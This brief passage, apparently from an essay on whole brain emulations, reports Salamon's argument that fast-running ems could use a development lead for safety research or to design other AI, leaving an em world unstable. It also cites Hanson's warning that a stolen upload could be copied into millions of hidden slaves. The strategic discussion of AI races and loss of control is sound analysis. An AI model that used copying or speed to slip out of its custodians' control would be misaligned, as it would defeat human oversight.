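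Even a custodian who had ems first would not stay ahead for long. Salamon pointed out that a four-year lead would give ems running at a thousand times human speed 4,000 years of their own time to work on safety. But they could also use that speed to design other kinds of AI, so she did not regard a world of ems as stable. A custodian short of money might also start renting copies out, and a thief could do the same with one stolen file. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies could end up working as slaves in hiding.
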